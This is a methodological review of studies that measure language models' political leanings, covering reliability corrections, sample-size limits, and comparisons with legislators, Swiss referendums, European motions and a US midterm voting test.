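Suppose the positions measured by forced pairs and by readers' judgments of open answers have a true correlation of 0.8, and the two measures have reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.8. Measurement error multiplies the true correlation by the square root of the product of the reliabilities, which is about 0.75, so the researcher will observe a correlation of about 0.60. Even a perfect relationship would produce an observed correlation of only about 0.75.

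A weak correlation with a benchmark is easier to interpret when we know the highest correlation that the benchmark's reliability allows. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), 25 models answered 300 questions about their own habits, such as caution and wordiness, and 151 people rated samples of the models' writing. The average ratings had reliabilities of 0.31 to 0.62, which limited the correlations between self-descriptions and ratings to about 0.55 to 0.78. The actual correlations averaged 0.09, which is too low to blame on noisy ratings. The models' self-descriptions were highly consistent but had little to do with how people rated their writing.

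Dividing the observed correlation by the ceiling gives an estimate of the true one. In Contreras's study this raised the correlation for wordiness from 0.40 to 0.71, the only one of five that was substantial. The correction is easy to misuse, however:

- The reliabilities must allow for changes in wording and proposals as well as for repeats. Repeats at temperature zero alone would put the reliability close to 1, and the correction would do almost nothing.
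- Underestimating the reliabilities makes the corrected figure too high. An observed 0.60 with estimated reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 becomes 1.10, which is impossible.
- Only random error goes away. If both methods share a bias, the correction makes the misleading correlation larger.

Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, correct the correlations in Campbell and Fiske's table for measurement error, which they estimate by using several questions for each measure. They then test statistically whether the correlations that should be higher are higher. Their example uses data on 18,047 people, whereas studies of chatbots have far fewer cases because each model counts as one.

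### Too few models, and too similar

A correlation across eight models is very uncertain. The usual method converts the correlation *r* to

*z* = ½ log ( (1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*) )

which has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3) for *n* models. A correlation of 0.6 gives *z* = 0.69, and with eight models the standard error is 0.45. The 95% interval for *z* runs from −0.18 to 1.57, which converts back to correlations from −0.18 to 0.92.

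| Number of models | 95% interval for an observed correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 8 | −0.18 to 0.92 |
| 25 | 0.27 to 0.80 |
| 50 | 0.39 to 0.75 |

Failing to find a correlation proves just as little. Barmettler compared eight models' positions on a questionnaire with the direction of their referendum votes and found a correlation of −0.25. By the same formula, the interval is roughly −0.81 to 0.55, so the data are consistent with anything from a strong negative relationship to a moderate positive one. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. Asking each model thousands more questions makes the measurement of its position more reliable but doesn't increase the number of models in the sample.

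The formula also assumes that the models are independent, which is rarely true because versions of the same model share training data and methods and often give similar answers. A study of 24 models in eight families of three would contain only eight independent cases if the versions in each family scored identically on both measures. Desai and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole families when they calculate their intervals. Barmettler averaged the scores of the 66 models in the questionnaire part of the study within 27 families and reached the same conclusions. Contreras left out one developer at a time, which shows whether a result depends on a single company. None of these methods fully solves the problem, because different companies also train on much of the same text.

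#### Restricted range

Similarity among the models is another difficulty, because a correlation depends on how much the cases differ. Barmettler found that the 66 models differed less on the main political axis than members of the same party did in four of the six large Swiss parties.

Suppose a questionnaire correlates at 0.8 with voting records among legislators, and the models' positions on the questionnaire vary only 30% as much as the legislators' do. If the questionnaire works equally well for both, with the same amount of error, the expected correlation among the models is

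0.8 × 0.3 / √(1 − 0.8² + 0.8² × 0.3²) ≈ 0.37

The weak correlation would come from the models' similarity and not from any fault in the questionnaire.

Adding models deliberately trained to be partisan would widen the range of positions, but it can make agreement look stronger than it is. With one group far to the left and another far to the right, almost any political test will produce a high correlation, much as the gap between the parties inflated the correlation for ChatGPT's ranking of senators. It helps to also report the correlation within each group and the typical difference between the two measures in scale units.

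### What makes a benchmark external

Real votes, expert placements and people's ratings can serve as outside benchmarks. Positions from another language model, including those of politicians it simulates, don't qualify, because the two models may make the same errors.

Contreras found signs of this for responsiveness, roughly how well a model adapts to the user and engages with the question. The models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with ratings by three other language models but at only 0.18 with people's ratings. No language model rated texts by models from its own company, and controlling for the texts' length and formatting did not remove the difference. Contreras treats the result as suggestive because it rests on 25 models and one uncorrected test. A researcher who had used only the language models as judges would have thought the self-descriptions were fairly accurate. Adding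 more language models as judges wouldn't have helped if they shared the same bias.

A study can use several methods and still depend on one model. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) combines four measures into an index. One uses GPT-4o mini to classify the chatbots' policy recommendations as left- or right-leaning, and another uses it to rate how favourably they describe public figures. If GPT-4o mini tends to classify progressive policies as centrist, both measures will be off in the same direction.

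Rozado's comparison of chatbots' wording with the phrases that Democrats and Republicans use in Congress needs no such judge. Rozado checked the measure on a million articles from 48 news outlets, where it correlated at 0.80 with ratings of the outlets by the media-rating company AllSides. This is proper outside evidence, though it concerns journalists' wording. Rozado suggests that chatbots could use more Democratic phrases because phrases such as "health insurance" may be more common in everyday language than "balanced budget", rather than because of any political leaning.

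Human benchmarks also have problems. The raters in Contreras's study often disagreed, and a few raters from one party could make a balanced answer look slanted. Real votes are stronger evidence than ratings, but the results may be in a model's training data. Barmettler therefore compared how well models agreed with the results of referendums held before and after the models' release.

Agreement among political quizzes shows even less if nobody has checked any of them against outside evidence. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) describes the same circularity in tests of machine intelligence. A new test that agrees with older ones may measure something real, but that something could just be how much computation went into training the models. Similarly, political quizzes that agree could all be measuring how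 strongly developers trained the models to avoid offensive answers.

### Matching ranks and matching locations

As with the ratings of senators, a high correlation doesn't show that two measures put the models in the same place. Suppose forced pairs place three chatbots at −6, −4 and −2 on a left-right scale centered at 0, and an outside benchmark places them at 1, 3 and 5. The correlation is 1, but the forced pairs put all three chatbots on the left and the benchmark puts them all on the right.

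Ranks are enough to show that one chatbot is further left than another, but showing that a chatbot is left of the average voter requires a shared scale, with people and models answering the same questions. Aldahoul and colleagues built such scales from votes in Congress, Supreme Court cases and a large survey of voters. Campbell and Fiske's criteria concern only correlations. According to Marsh and colleagues, agreement on average levels was added later.

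Even identical questions don't guarantee a shared scale, because a question may work differently for people and for models. Psychologists call the required condition measurement invariance: people and models with the same underlying position must have the same chances of giving each answer. Sühr and colleagues illustrate it with a simple model in which the answer to question *i* is

*X<sub>i</sub>* = *α<sub>i</sub>* + *λ<sub>i</sub>* · *ξ* + *ε<sub>i</sub>*

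where *ξ* is the underlying position, *λ<sub>i</sub>* is how strongly the answer depends on it, *α<sub>i</sub>* is the starting level and *ε<sub>i</sub>* is random error. Suppose developers train all models never to favour a ban on abortion, whatever else they favour. This would change *α* for that question, and a scale based on people's answers would place every model too far left. The order of the models would stay the same, so a correlation across them couldn't reveal the error.

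Matching the average person is weak evidence too. Sühr and colleagues note that in personality tests with reversed questions, a model that always gives the same answer ends up near the middle of the scale, where most human averages are. In a balanced political test, a chatbot choosing at random would also land near the centre and seem to agree with the median voter. Agreement is stronger evidence when a bad measure would probably not have produced it, as when a chatbot's forced choices correctly predict that its open answers will lean left on climate and right on policing.

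Barmettler had a more practical reason to be careful about locations. The questionnaire allowed four answers but the referendums allowed only yes or no, and this difference alone lowers agreement with every party. The comparison therefore relies on which parties each model agreed with most.

### Known groups

A known-groups test uses models whose political leaning the researcher has reason to know in advance, usually because someone trained them on partisan text. A good measure should place a model trained on left-wing text to the left of the original model, and one trained on right-wing text to its right.

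In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned one version of GPT-4.1 on left-leaning answers to 200 economics questions and another on right-leaning answers, all written in dry academic prose. Both versions then moved in the expected direction on most other topics, including criminal justice and the environment. Their answers to neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed. GPT-4.1 scored the open answers, but forced choices that needed no judge showed the same pattern across topics.

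This is good evidence that forced choices can detect a political change. It also shows how a test might pass for the wrong reason. Graham and colleagues asked the same models 160 questions about physical directions, such as whether to turn left or right at a fork. The original model picked the right-hand option (right, clockwise, starboard or east) 47% of the time. The three right-trained versions did so 54% to 55% of the time, and the three left-trained versions 39% to 42%. Part of what the models learned was evidently an association with the words themselves. A political test that labels its options "left" and "right" could pick up this association as well as any change in policy choices, so the proposals should not carry those labels.

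Other tests have given mixed results. *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models* (2025) found that further training made it easier for political quizzes to separate models with neighbouring positions, which is harder than telling the far left from the far right. Yet *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that models' scores on that test changed in counter-intuitive ways after further training. Such a result could mean either that the test missed a real change or that the training didn't change the models' politics as intended. In a milder case from Rozado, quizzes placed a model trained to be right-wing on the right, but it used Republican phrases only slightly more than Democratic ones.

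Researchers can also prompt a model to answer as a conservative or a progressive. This is cheaper, but a failure may only mean that the model imitates them badly. Khan and colleagues found that models prompted to answer as people from a particular country gave erratic results, even with optimized prompts.

A measure can pass a known-groups test and still misplace the original model. Suppose it places the original at −4, the left-trained version at −7 and the right-trained version at +1. If it puts every model three points too far left, the true positions are −1, −4 and +4. The differences between the models are the same in both sets of numbers, so the test can't distinguish an original model that leans clearly left from one that is close to the centre.

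Training a "balanced" version of a model doesn't establish where the scale's neutral point is. Graham and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 on economics answers meant to favour neither side, and it scored to the right of the original. They conclude that the balanced answers still had right-wing implications relative to the original model. The same result could also be evidence that the original leaned left. Choosing between these readings requires a definition of balance from outside the experiment.

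### Whether there is anything to measure

Sühr and colleagues doubt that better benchmarks alone would make human tests suitable for language models. They compare giving a model such a test to attaching a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, where the monitor may show a number even though the robot has no pulse. In their view, treating the model's score as a measure of a human trait is an "ontological error", a mistake about what kind of thing the model is. Psychologists develop such a test for a particular population and have to show again that it works before using it on a different one.

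It is unclear what the population would be for language models. Thousands are available, but many are variants of a few originals, and there is no obvious way to draw a representative sample. Researchers also disagree on whether a model is like one person or like a population that gives different answers under different prompts. Campbell and Fiske's table treats each model as one person, so a model that takes opposite sides under different prompts would appear as a moderate.

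The evidence partly supports the sceptics. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) examined tests of sexism, racism and morality and found that models' scores correlated only weakly or even negatively with their behaviour. In people, such scores predict behaviour to some extent. Sühr and colleagues recommend developing new tests based on how models actually differ.

Contreras's study followed that advice by asking models about habits such as refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers, but most of the self-descriptions still did not match what readers saw. Replacing human traits with ones designed for language models is therefore not enough. However, Contreras asked models to describe themselves, whereas a forced-choice test has them choose between policies, and those choices may be closer to what the models do elsewhere.

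Aldahoul and colleagues answer the philosophical objection by defining ideology functionally, as a pattern of behaviour. They also point out that political scientists use ideological scales for voters, although classic studies found that fewer than 20% of voters hold ideologically consistent views. If a scale can usefully summarize such voters' views, a lack of inner conviction is no reason not to use one for chatbots.

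Defining a model's political position functionally, as a summary of its choices, supports weaker claims than researchers often want to make. A summary of a model's choices between 150 proposals is accurate for those choices under those prompts, whether or not the model has a hidden trait that produces them. But using the summary to predict how the model will answer a voter's question about immigration requires it to hold beyond the data it came from. Neither a functional definition nor proof that the model has beliefs would guarantee that. The evidence needed is a high correlation between the results of forced pairs and those of other methods, across enough models to rule out chance.

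## Comparisons with legislators, voters and referendums

Several researchers have placed language models on scales built from parliamentary votes, referendums or surveys of voters. The models mostly accepted or rejected one proposal at a time, so the results are only indirectly relevant to the pairwise method. Votes on bills are the most similar to pairwise comparisons, because each vote is a forced choice between the bill and current law.

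### Models beside American politicians and voters

Aldahoul and colleagues made the broadest American comparison. They gave 31 models, from the very small Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4.5, three sets of questions that people had already answered:

- 495 bills and resolutions from the 118th Congress (2023 to 2024), on which 551 legislators had cast 271,910 votes
- 59 Supreme Court cases from the 2024 term
- 46 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 Americans

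The comparisons with Congress and the Court used W-NOMINATE, a version of Poole and Rosenthal's method, to scale the models together with the legislators and justices. The survey comparison used principal components, and the main axis explained 32% of the variation in the answers.

| Comparison | Where the models stood |
|---|---|
| Congress, main (party) dimension | Between the two parties |
| Congress, second dimension (civil rights and social justice) | The median model was more liberal than 86% of Democrats |
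| Supreme Court | Mostly between the two blocs, with many just on the liberal side of Neil Gorsuch |
| Voters | Mostly close to strong Democrats |

On the voters' scale, the average strong Democrat scored −3 and the average strong Republican about +4.2. GPT-4o and Gemma 27B were well to the left of the average strong Democrat. Even the two most conservative models, Llama 3.2 1B and Falcon 3, were to the left of the average woman.

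The same models can look moderate beside legislators and left-wing beside voters. The two parties in Congress are far apart, so a model between them can still be to the left of most voters. Comparing a model with a group's average also makes the model look more extreme. Strong Democrats disagree with one another on some questions, which pulls their average towards the centre. A model that always gives the liberal answer will be to the left of that average, as many individual Democrats are.

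The models' own answers helped to set the axes for Congress and the Court. The models made up only about 5% of the choosers in the Congress comparison, but they outnumbered the nine justices by more than three to one, so the Court axis may mostly reflect what divides the models. The second dimension in Congress could also partly reflect differences between models and politicians. It is safer to fit the axes to people alone and then place the models on them.

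#### Moderate or erratic

Many Supreme Court decisions are unanimous, so a moderate justice agrees with both blocs much of the time. The models often disagreed with both. A model that misunderstands the cases or answers them arbitrarily would also often disagree with both blocs, and would score between them without having moderate views.

Erratic answers may also explain some models' positions in Congress. Llama 3.2 1B was the most conservative model on the second dimension, but its answers about the bills changed more on repetition than any other model's. Its repeated answers had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.63, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with a median above 0.95 across models. This inconsistency could have pulled it away from the liberal cluster.

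The order of the models also differed between tests. GPT-4o was the most liberal model in the comparison with justices and among the most liberal in the comparison with voters, but Grok's and Gemma 9B's votes matched those of the Democrats in Congress most often. The votes of the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 matched the Democrats' more, while those of the 70-billion-parameter version matched the Republicans' more.

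Erratic answers to forced pairs can also pull a model's estimated position towards the centre. One safeguard is to include pairs in which nearly all legislators supported one bill and opposed the other. A moderate model should usually pick the popular bill, while a model answering at random will pick it about half the time.

#### Pretending to be a legislator, judge or voter

Aldahoul and colleagues told models to pretend to be legislators, judges or voters. This may get answers from models that would otherwise decline, but it also makes the question ambiguous. A model playing a member of the House could give its own preference or guess how a typical member would vote. Guesses about an unspecified member would tend to fall between the parties, as the models' votes did.

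Guessing explains the survey results less well, because the models were far to the left of the typical voter they were supposed to be playing, although they could have been guessing badly. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) compared models' leanings on 32 Supreme Court cases with public opinion and with the leanings of the models' training texts. The models' leanings closely followed those of the training texts but did not correlate strongly with public opinion.

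The effect of the role is impossible to isolate here, because each role came with its own questions and answer options. To isolate it, a researcher would have to ask the same questions under all three roles and without any role. With forced pairs too, if a model is asked for its own preference in one study and asked to play a voter in another, a difference between the two positions may come from the role.

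#### Opposing views on different issues

The models' overall positions hid large differences between issues. Mistral Nemo was strongly liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion, but strongly conservative on gun control and the police. Grok, for example, was most conservative on climate, and DeepSeek on government spending. GPT-4o came closest to a consistent partisan, with views near or to the left of the average strong Democrat on nearly every issue.

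Aldahoul and colleagues also measured inconsistency by scoring each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, then calculating the variance of each model's and each person's answers. The median voter had a variance of about 0.8, strong partisans averaged 0.6, and the median legislator had 0.37 on congressional votes.

This number contains less information than it seems to. When every answer is +1 or −1 and the average is *m*, the variance is always

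1 − *m*²

A voter who gives 33 liberal and 13 conservative answers has an average of −0.43 and a variance of 0.81. Anyone whose average is near zero must have a variance near 1, whether they hold extreme views that cancel out, hold mild views on everything or toss a coin. The variance therefore can't show that a moderate average conceals extreme views. Most models were more consistent than the median voter when measured by variance, but most were less consistent when measured by the uncertainty of their estimated positions.

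The scores for each issue are better evidence, although some are based on very few questions. The survey had eight questions on the police, six on gun control and only four on immigration. If a model answered four questions at random, with equal odds for each side, all four answers would fall on the same side one time in eight. A pairwise study could do better by comparing, say, 20 proposals on each issue and checking whether the scores stay the same when half the proposals are left out.

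#### Forced answers and conversations

Aldahoul and colleagues also ran an experiment that bears on whether forced answers predict anything outside the test. They asked 1,500 people about four policy proposals. Before answering a random selection of the questions, people talked for at least three minutes with a chatbot that had an extreme score on the issue. Those conversations made people about 5 percentage points more likely to give the chatbot's answer, which the researchers had not shown them. Only 3.5% of the messages asked for the chatbot's position, and two-thirds asked for information.

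This suggests that a model's forced answers have something in common with what it tells users. However, each question was paired with only one chatbot. People in the comparison group typically answered in about 16 seconds, so spending several minutes on a proposal might have changed people's minds whatever the chatbot said. Giving the same question to two chatbots with opposite forced answers would separate these explanations.

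### A Swiss questionnaire and 48 referendums

Barmettler compared two kinds of political test in Switzerland. The first was Smartvote, an online questionnaire that helps voters find candidates who share their views. Barmettler used 67 of its questions, which 184 members of the National Council, the larger chamber of parliament, had answered before the 2023 election. He gave the same questions to 72 models and kept the 66 that answered enough of them.

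Barmettler fitted the principal components to the politicians' answers alone, then placed the models on the resulting map. All 66 models fell in a narrow area to the left of the average politician, closest to the Green Liberals and the centre party Die Mitte. Barmettler found no detectable difference between models from different countries or between open and closed models.

The second test used 48 national referendums from March 2021 to March 2026. Nine leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, read official information about each proposal and voted yes or no. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the time in the main condition, which left eight usable models. Barmettler compared their votes with the recommendations of six parties.

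For each model, Barmettler correlated the parties' left-to-right order with how much the model agreed with them. A negative correlation means the model agreed more with parties on the left. The average was −0.77 on the questionnaire and +0.34 in the referendums.

A model can have a positive correlation even if its favourite party is in the centre, so the positive figure doesn't mean that the models had become right-wing. For example, the correlation would be +0.37 for a model that agreed most with the centrist Die Mitte, then with the centre-right FDP, the Green Liberals, the Greens, the right-wing Swiss People's Party and finally the Social Democrats. Five of the eight models did agree most with Die Mitte. Compared with the questionnaire, agreement with the Social Democrats fell by 37 percentage points, while agreement with the FDP fell by only 6.

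The models' questionnaire positions had a correlation of −0.25 with whether they sided more with the Social Democrats or the Swiss People's Party in the referendums, but this estimate is too uncertain to support a firm conclusion (*p* = 0.55). The evidence for the shift in agreement is stronger, because all eight correlations moved in the same direction. If each had been equally likely to move either way, this would have happened less than 1% of the time. But the models all voted on the same 48 proposals, so the test can't show whether the shift would also occur with other proposals.

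#### Why the two tests might disagree

Barmettler's main explanation is that models agree with progressive principles but become cautious when they face concrete policies and their costs. The contrast between the tests is less clear than this suggests, because one Smartvote question is about a concrete policy, introducing a Swiss minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. The questionnaire also came with arguments for and against each proposal, while the main referendum test gave only a summary.

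A model with one fixed position could also produce both results if the referendums proposed larger changes than the questionnaire. Suppose the current law is at 0 on a left-right scale, and everyone votes for whichever is closer, the proposal or the current law:

| Chooser | Ideal point | Proposal at −1.5 | Proposal at −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing party | −3 | yes | yes |
| Language model | −1 | yes | no |
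| Centre party | 0 | no | no |

The model agrees with the left-wing party on the moderate proposal and with the centre party on the radical one. This fits the models' position on the Smartvote map, near the Green Liberals and Die Mitte, but nobody has measured how far each Swiss proposal was from existing law. Forced pairwise choices have the same problem when the option pool is unbalanced.

The change from four possible answers to two may also have affected the results. Barmettler argues that merging the answers could not reverse the pattern across parties. This addresses the arithmetic of merging answers, but models may also choose differently when "rather yes" is unavailable, just as GPT-4o's choices between countries depended on whether it could answer neutrally.

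Barmettler gave the questionnaire only in German. The main referendum results also come from the German texts, so language can't explain the difference between the two tests, but both might have given different results in French or Italian. GPT-5.4 voted the same way in all four national languages in 97.9% of the referendums, while Mistral Large did so in only 50%. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight open-weight models in 14 languages and found that language, wording and answer format can all change a model's measured position.

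Some models may also have memorized the results. GPT-5.4's answers matched the majority of Swiss voters in 97.9% of the referendums. Barmettler found no significant drop in agreement for votes held after a model's release, but the samples were small. There were only eight such votes each for Command A and Llama 4 Maverick, and neither model had matched the results nearly as closely as GPT-5.4.

Memory of the vote results could explain the shift towards the centre. A model that repeats the results will agree most with the parties that win most often, and centre parties have an advantage because they can form a majority with either side. Barmettler argues that memory could not explain the shift because knowing the result doesn't determine which party a model agrees with, but this overlooks the indirect effect. Using proposals that have not yet gone to a vote would avoid the problem.

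### Aversion to change

Grok 4.20 voted no in 45 of the 48 referendums and Mistral Large in 40. Voting no this often can look like a right-wing position. If a right-wing party recommends a no vote on 70% of proposals, a model that always votes no will agree with it 70% of the time, whatever the proposals contain.

Barmettler tested this by separating the proposals for which yes was the progressive answer from those for which it was the conservative answer:

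| Model | Progressive proposals rejected | Conservative proposals rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 21 of 23 | 16 of 17 |
| Mistral Large | 18 of 23 | 15 of 17 |

Both models rejected the two kinds at similar rates, so their votes look more like aversion to change than like a right-wing position. They could still have a left-right position, since rejecting nearly everything would largely hide it. Aversion to change also can't fully explain the shift between the two tests, because the other six models voted yes 45% to 65% of the time and their agreement shifted away from the left too.

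Grok voted no more consistently across languages than Mistral did. Grok voted yes 6% to 17% of the time, depending on the language. Mistral voted yes 17% of the time in German but 82% in Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers, though it refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions. A general aversion to change should appear in every language, so Mistral's no votes in German may have had another cause.

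#### Change or the word "no"

A model might simply favour the word "no". In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested five models on questions about legal texts, wording the same question in different ways. For example, he asked whether a contract clause was valid or void, whether the model agreed that it was valid, and whether it disagreed. Braun concludes that in English the models lean towards "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement. He found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

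The counts better fit a different interpretation, that the models tended to reject the statement they were given, whether that required "yes" or "no". In the neutral English version, Llama 3.1 8B chose the first answer, such as "valid", 2,915 times. It should therefore have said "no" 2,915 times when asked whether it disagreed with that answer, but it did so only 1,390 times. The other four models also said "no" less often than their neutral answers implied. Alternatively, the models may have favoured the first answer in the neutral version, which would have made its count too high.

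In a referendum, "no" always means keeping the current law, so a model's "no" votes could reflect a preference for the word "no", a habit of rejecting statements or an aversion to change. Asking whether the current law should stay in force would help separate these explanations, because a model averse to change would then have to answer "yes".

In a forced choice between two reforms, a model can't say no or keep the current law, but it may still pick the smaller reform each time. A researcher can allow for this by rating how far each proposal departs from current law (*d*) and adding this to the regression described earlier:

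*s* = −*b*(*x* − *z*)² − *c* · *d* + constant

Here *c* measures the aversion to change. If the left-wing proposals in the pool mostly make larger changes than the right-wing ones, leaving out *d* will make a cautious model look more right-wing than it is. The pool needs large and small changes among both left-wing and right-wing proposals, or the regression can't separate caution from ideology.

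### Parliamentary motions in three countries

Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) used far more proposals in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*. They had models vote for or against 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish motions, with the option to abstain on the Spanish ones. They included every motion from the chosen period that the parties had voted on, which avoids the risk of picking an unbalanced set. The models were mostly small or old, such as Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini.

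Chen and colleagues placed the models using the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists rate Europe's parties on economic and cultural scales. They trained a regression to predict each party's ratings from its votes, then applied it to the models' votes. When they left out one party at a time, the regression accounted for 81% to 97% of the variation in the ratings.

The models were mostly placed in the centre or on the centre-left, and they agreed most often with left-wing parties and least often with the far right. In the Dutch results, the models voted most like parties on the left, such as GroenLinks-PvdA, but the regression did not place them near that party. It put them at about 5 to 6 on the cultural scale, while GroenLinks-PvdA stood between 1 and 2.

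Erratic votes could explain the mismatch. The regression was fitted to party votes, which follow regular patterns. If a model follows those patterns only loosely, the regression will tend to place it near the average party, even if its deviations lean left. The centre-left positions may therefore understate how left-wing the models' choices were when they did follow a political pattern.

A habit of voting for motions could have the opposite effect. If left-wing parties support more motions than right-wing ones, a model that approves almost everything will agree more with the left. Averaging over thousands of motions reduces the effect of random mistakes, but not of a constant habit. Rewording the prompt changed some individual votes, especially in the smaller models, but hardly changed the overall positions. The positions are therefore reliable, but they could still come from a voting habit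 rather than political views.

#### The effect of party names

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues told the models which party had proposed a motion, changing the party but not the text. Support tended to fall when the motion supposedly came from a right-wing party, such as the PVV in the Netherlands or VOX in Spain. GPT-4o mini showed this pattern strongly in all three countries. Other models reacted less predictably, and Mistral 7B became less supportive when told that a motion came from almost any Norwegian party.

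A forced choice between two named parties measures something different from a choice between their policies. A model may choose one party's proposals when they are unlabeled but choose the other party when both are named. Researchers who want to measure a model's position on policy should leave the names out, and those interested in the effect of names can compare results with and without them.

Predicting how politicians vote tests a model's knowledge of other people's positions rather than its own. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models predicted the votes of left-leaning and centrist members of the European Parliament more accurately than those of other members. Voting advice also depends on knowledge of others' positions, and it can err in an unexpected direction. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026), a model recommended the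 far-right AfD to 29% of a sample of German voters, while a method based on expert ratings of the parties recommended it to 20%.

### Four methods in one ranking

Rozado produced the four-measure index mentioned earlier for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank. It combines the measures of wording, policy recommendations and comments on public figures with results from three political quizzes. The study covered 20 conversational models, six base models (which have not been further trained into chatbots) and two models trained to be partisan.

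All four methods placed the conversational models to the left of centre on average. This is useful evidence about the direction of the lean, because three of the methods used open-ended text and the phrase measure did not depend on a language model's judgment. Base models scored near the centre in the quizzes but mildly left on the other three measures. Rozado suggests that the base models' incoherent quiz answers may have hidden a lean.

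The methods can agree on the direction and still rank the models differently. Rozado standardized the results of each method and averaged them into one ranking, but didn't report how strongly the methods correlated. A model 1.5 standard deviations left of average on one measure and 1.5 right of average on another would get the same combined score as a model at the average on both. Rozado published the models' responses and their labels, so other researchers could calculate the correlations.

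The combined ranking may also partly reflect how capable the models were. Four of the five models it rated least biased were small, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and less coherent text could have weakened their measured lean. Capability can't be the whole explanation, since Grok came second and Claude 3.5 Sonnet sixth.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to measure many language models with forced pairwise choices and correlate their positions with an outside benchmark. Mazeika et al. and Phan et al. used forced pairwise choices, but they compared the models with a language model's simulations of politicians.

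Fuentes-Jofre and Candia came closest. They used Bradley-Terry scores to compare the left-right gap on each proposal among real people with the gap among people played by a model. With the labelled scale, Qwen3-32B did better in France and Brazil than in Chile, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.8, depending on the order of the options. But its gaps were too large, about 2.7 times the human size in Chile. Forced pairs can therefore identify which proposals divide left from right while exaggerating the division. This comparison still tests how well a model imitates voters and doesn't measure the model's own position.

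Researchers could use the Swiss data to test whether language models' political positions predict their votes in referendums, without a new survey of people. The 67 Smartvote questions make 2,211 pairs of proposals. If a politician answered "yes" to one proposal and "rather no" to another, researchers can infer that the politician prefers the first. Language models could choose between the same pairs, and one statistical model could place politicians and language models on the same scale. Researchers could then compare the language models' positions with their votes in future referendums. If a politician gave the same answer to both proposals in a pair, that pair would have to count as missing for that politician. The study would also need far more than eight language models.

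## Deployed chatbots: forced votes, ordinary answers and users' judgments

A forced-choice score could match legislators' votes perfectly and still poorly predict what chatbots tell people. Few users ask a chatbot to pick "A" or "B" between two bills. They are more likely to ask what a carbon tax would cost or which candidate fits their views, usually in an app whose developer has made the chatbot careful about politics.

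### A forced vote in 479 races

In October 2026 Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 how to vote in the US midterm elections. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), a summary of TechCrunch's report on the test, gives the prompt as "Who should I vote for in the [race]? Name one candidate." In the same prompt, Convovo told the models not to hedge or describe both sides without choosing. It used the models' developer interfaces and let both search the web.

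IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) gives Grok's result in its headline, and the matching figure for GPT is 97% for the Democrats. Both are percentages of the answers that named a major party's candidate, not of races, so they leave out refusals and the few answers that named neither party's candidate. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, recalculated them from Convovo's published data, which cover 479 races with three answers per model for each race.

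| Answer | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Refusal | 313 | 375 |
| Other | 13 | 24 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

GPT named the Democrat in 75% of all its answers, and Grok named the Republican in 66%. There were too few refusals to change which party each model favored. Even if each model would have named the other major party's candidate every time it refused, Democrats would still have had 76% of GPT's major-party picks, and Republicans 67% of Grok's.

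GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones, so the models were not simply naming the likely winner. The party label did not decide everything either. Parikh told TechCrunch that Grok was more likely to suggest the Democrat when the Republican faced a scandal, such as claims of sexual harassment.

The prompt named only the race, so the models had to find the candidates themselves. The task was a forced choice but not a forced pairwise choice, so a model could recommend a candidate without looking up the opponent. GPT sometimes did this, searching only for the Democrat.

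### The role of web search

The two models' searches returned very different material. Grok's results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers, posts on X in 41%, and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. GPT's came mostly from Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. GPT's search terms were more often about candidates' views on healthcare and abortion, and Grok's were more often about their views on immigration, taxes, crime and energy.

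At TechCrunch's request, Parikh tested 30 races with search turned off and the candidates' names in the prompt. GPT picked the Democrat in 24 races and the Republican in one, and declined the other five. Grok declined 27 times and picked the Democrat in the remaining three. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is "in the weights", meaning in the model itself, while Grok's comes from what it searches for and finds.

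The evidence is good for GPT but weaker for Grok. A larger test without search had much the same pattern of refusals. 林 reports that Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT in only 43. But a refusal isn't evidence that a model has no preference, and Grok chose its own search terms in the main test, so a preference could have shaped the search. The larger test also listed the candidates' names and parties, which the main test did not. The right comparison for the main test is Convovo's run of the original question without search.

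A cleaner experiment would give both models the same documents, first the ones Grok found and then the ones GPT found. The search would explain most of the difference between the models if both models' preferences changed with the documents, and little of it if each model kept its preference.

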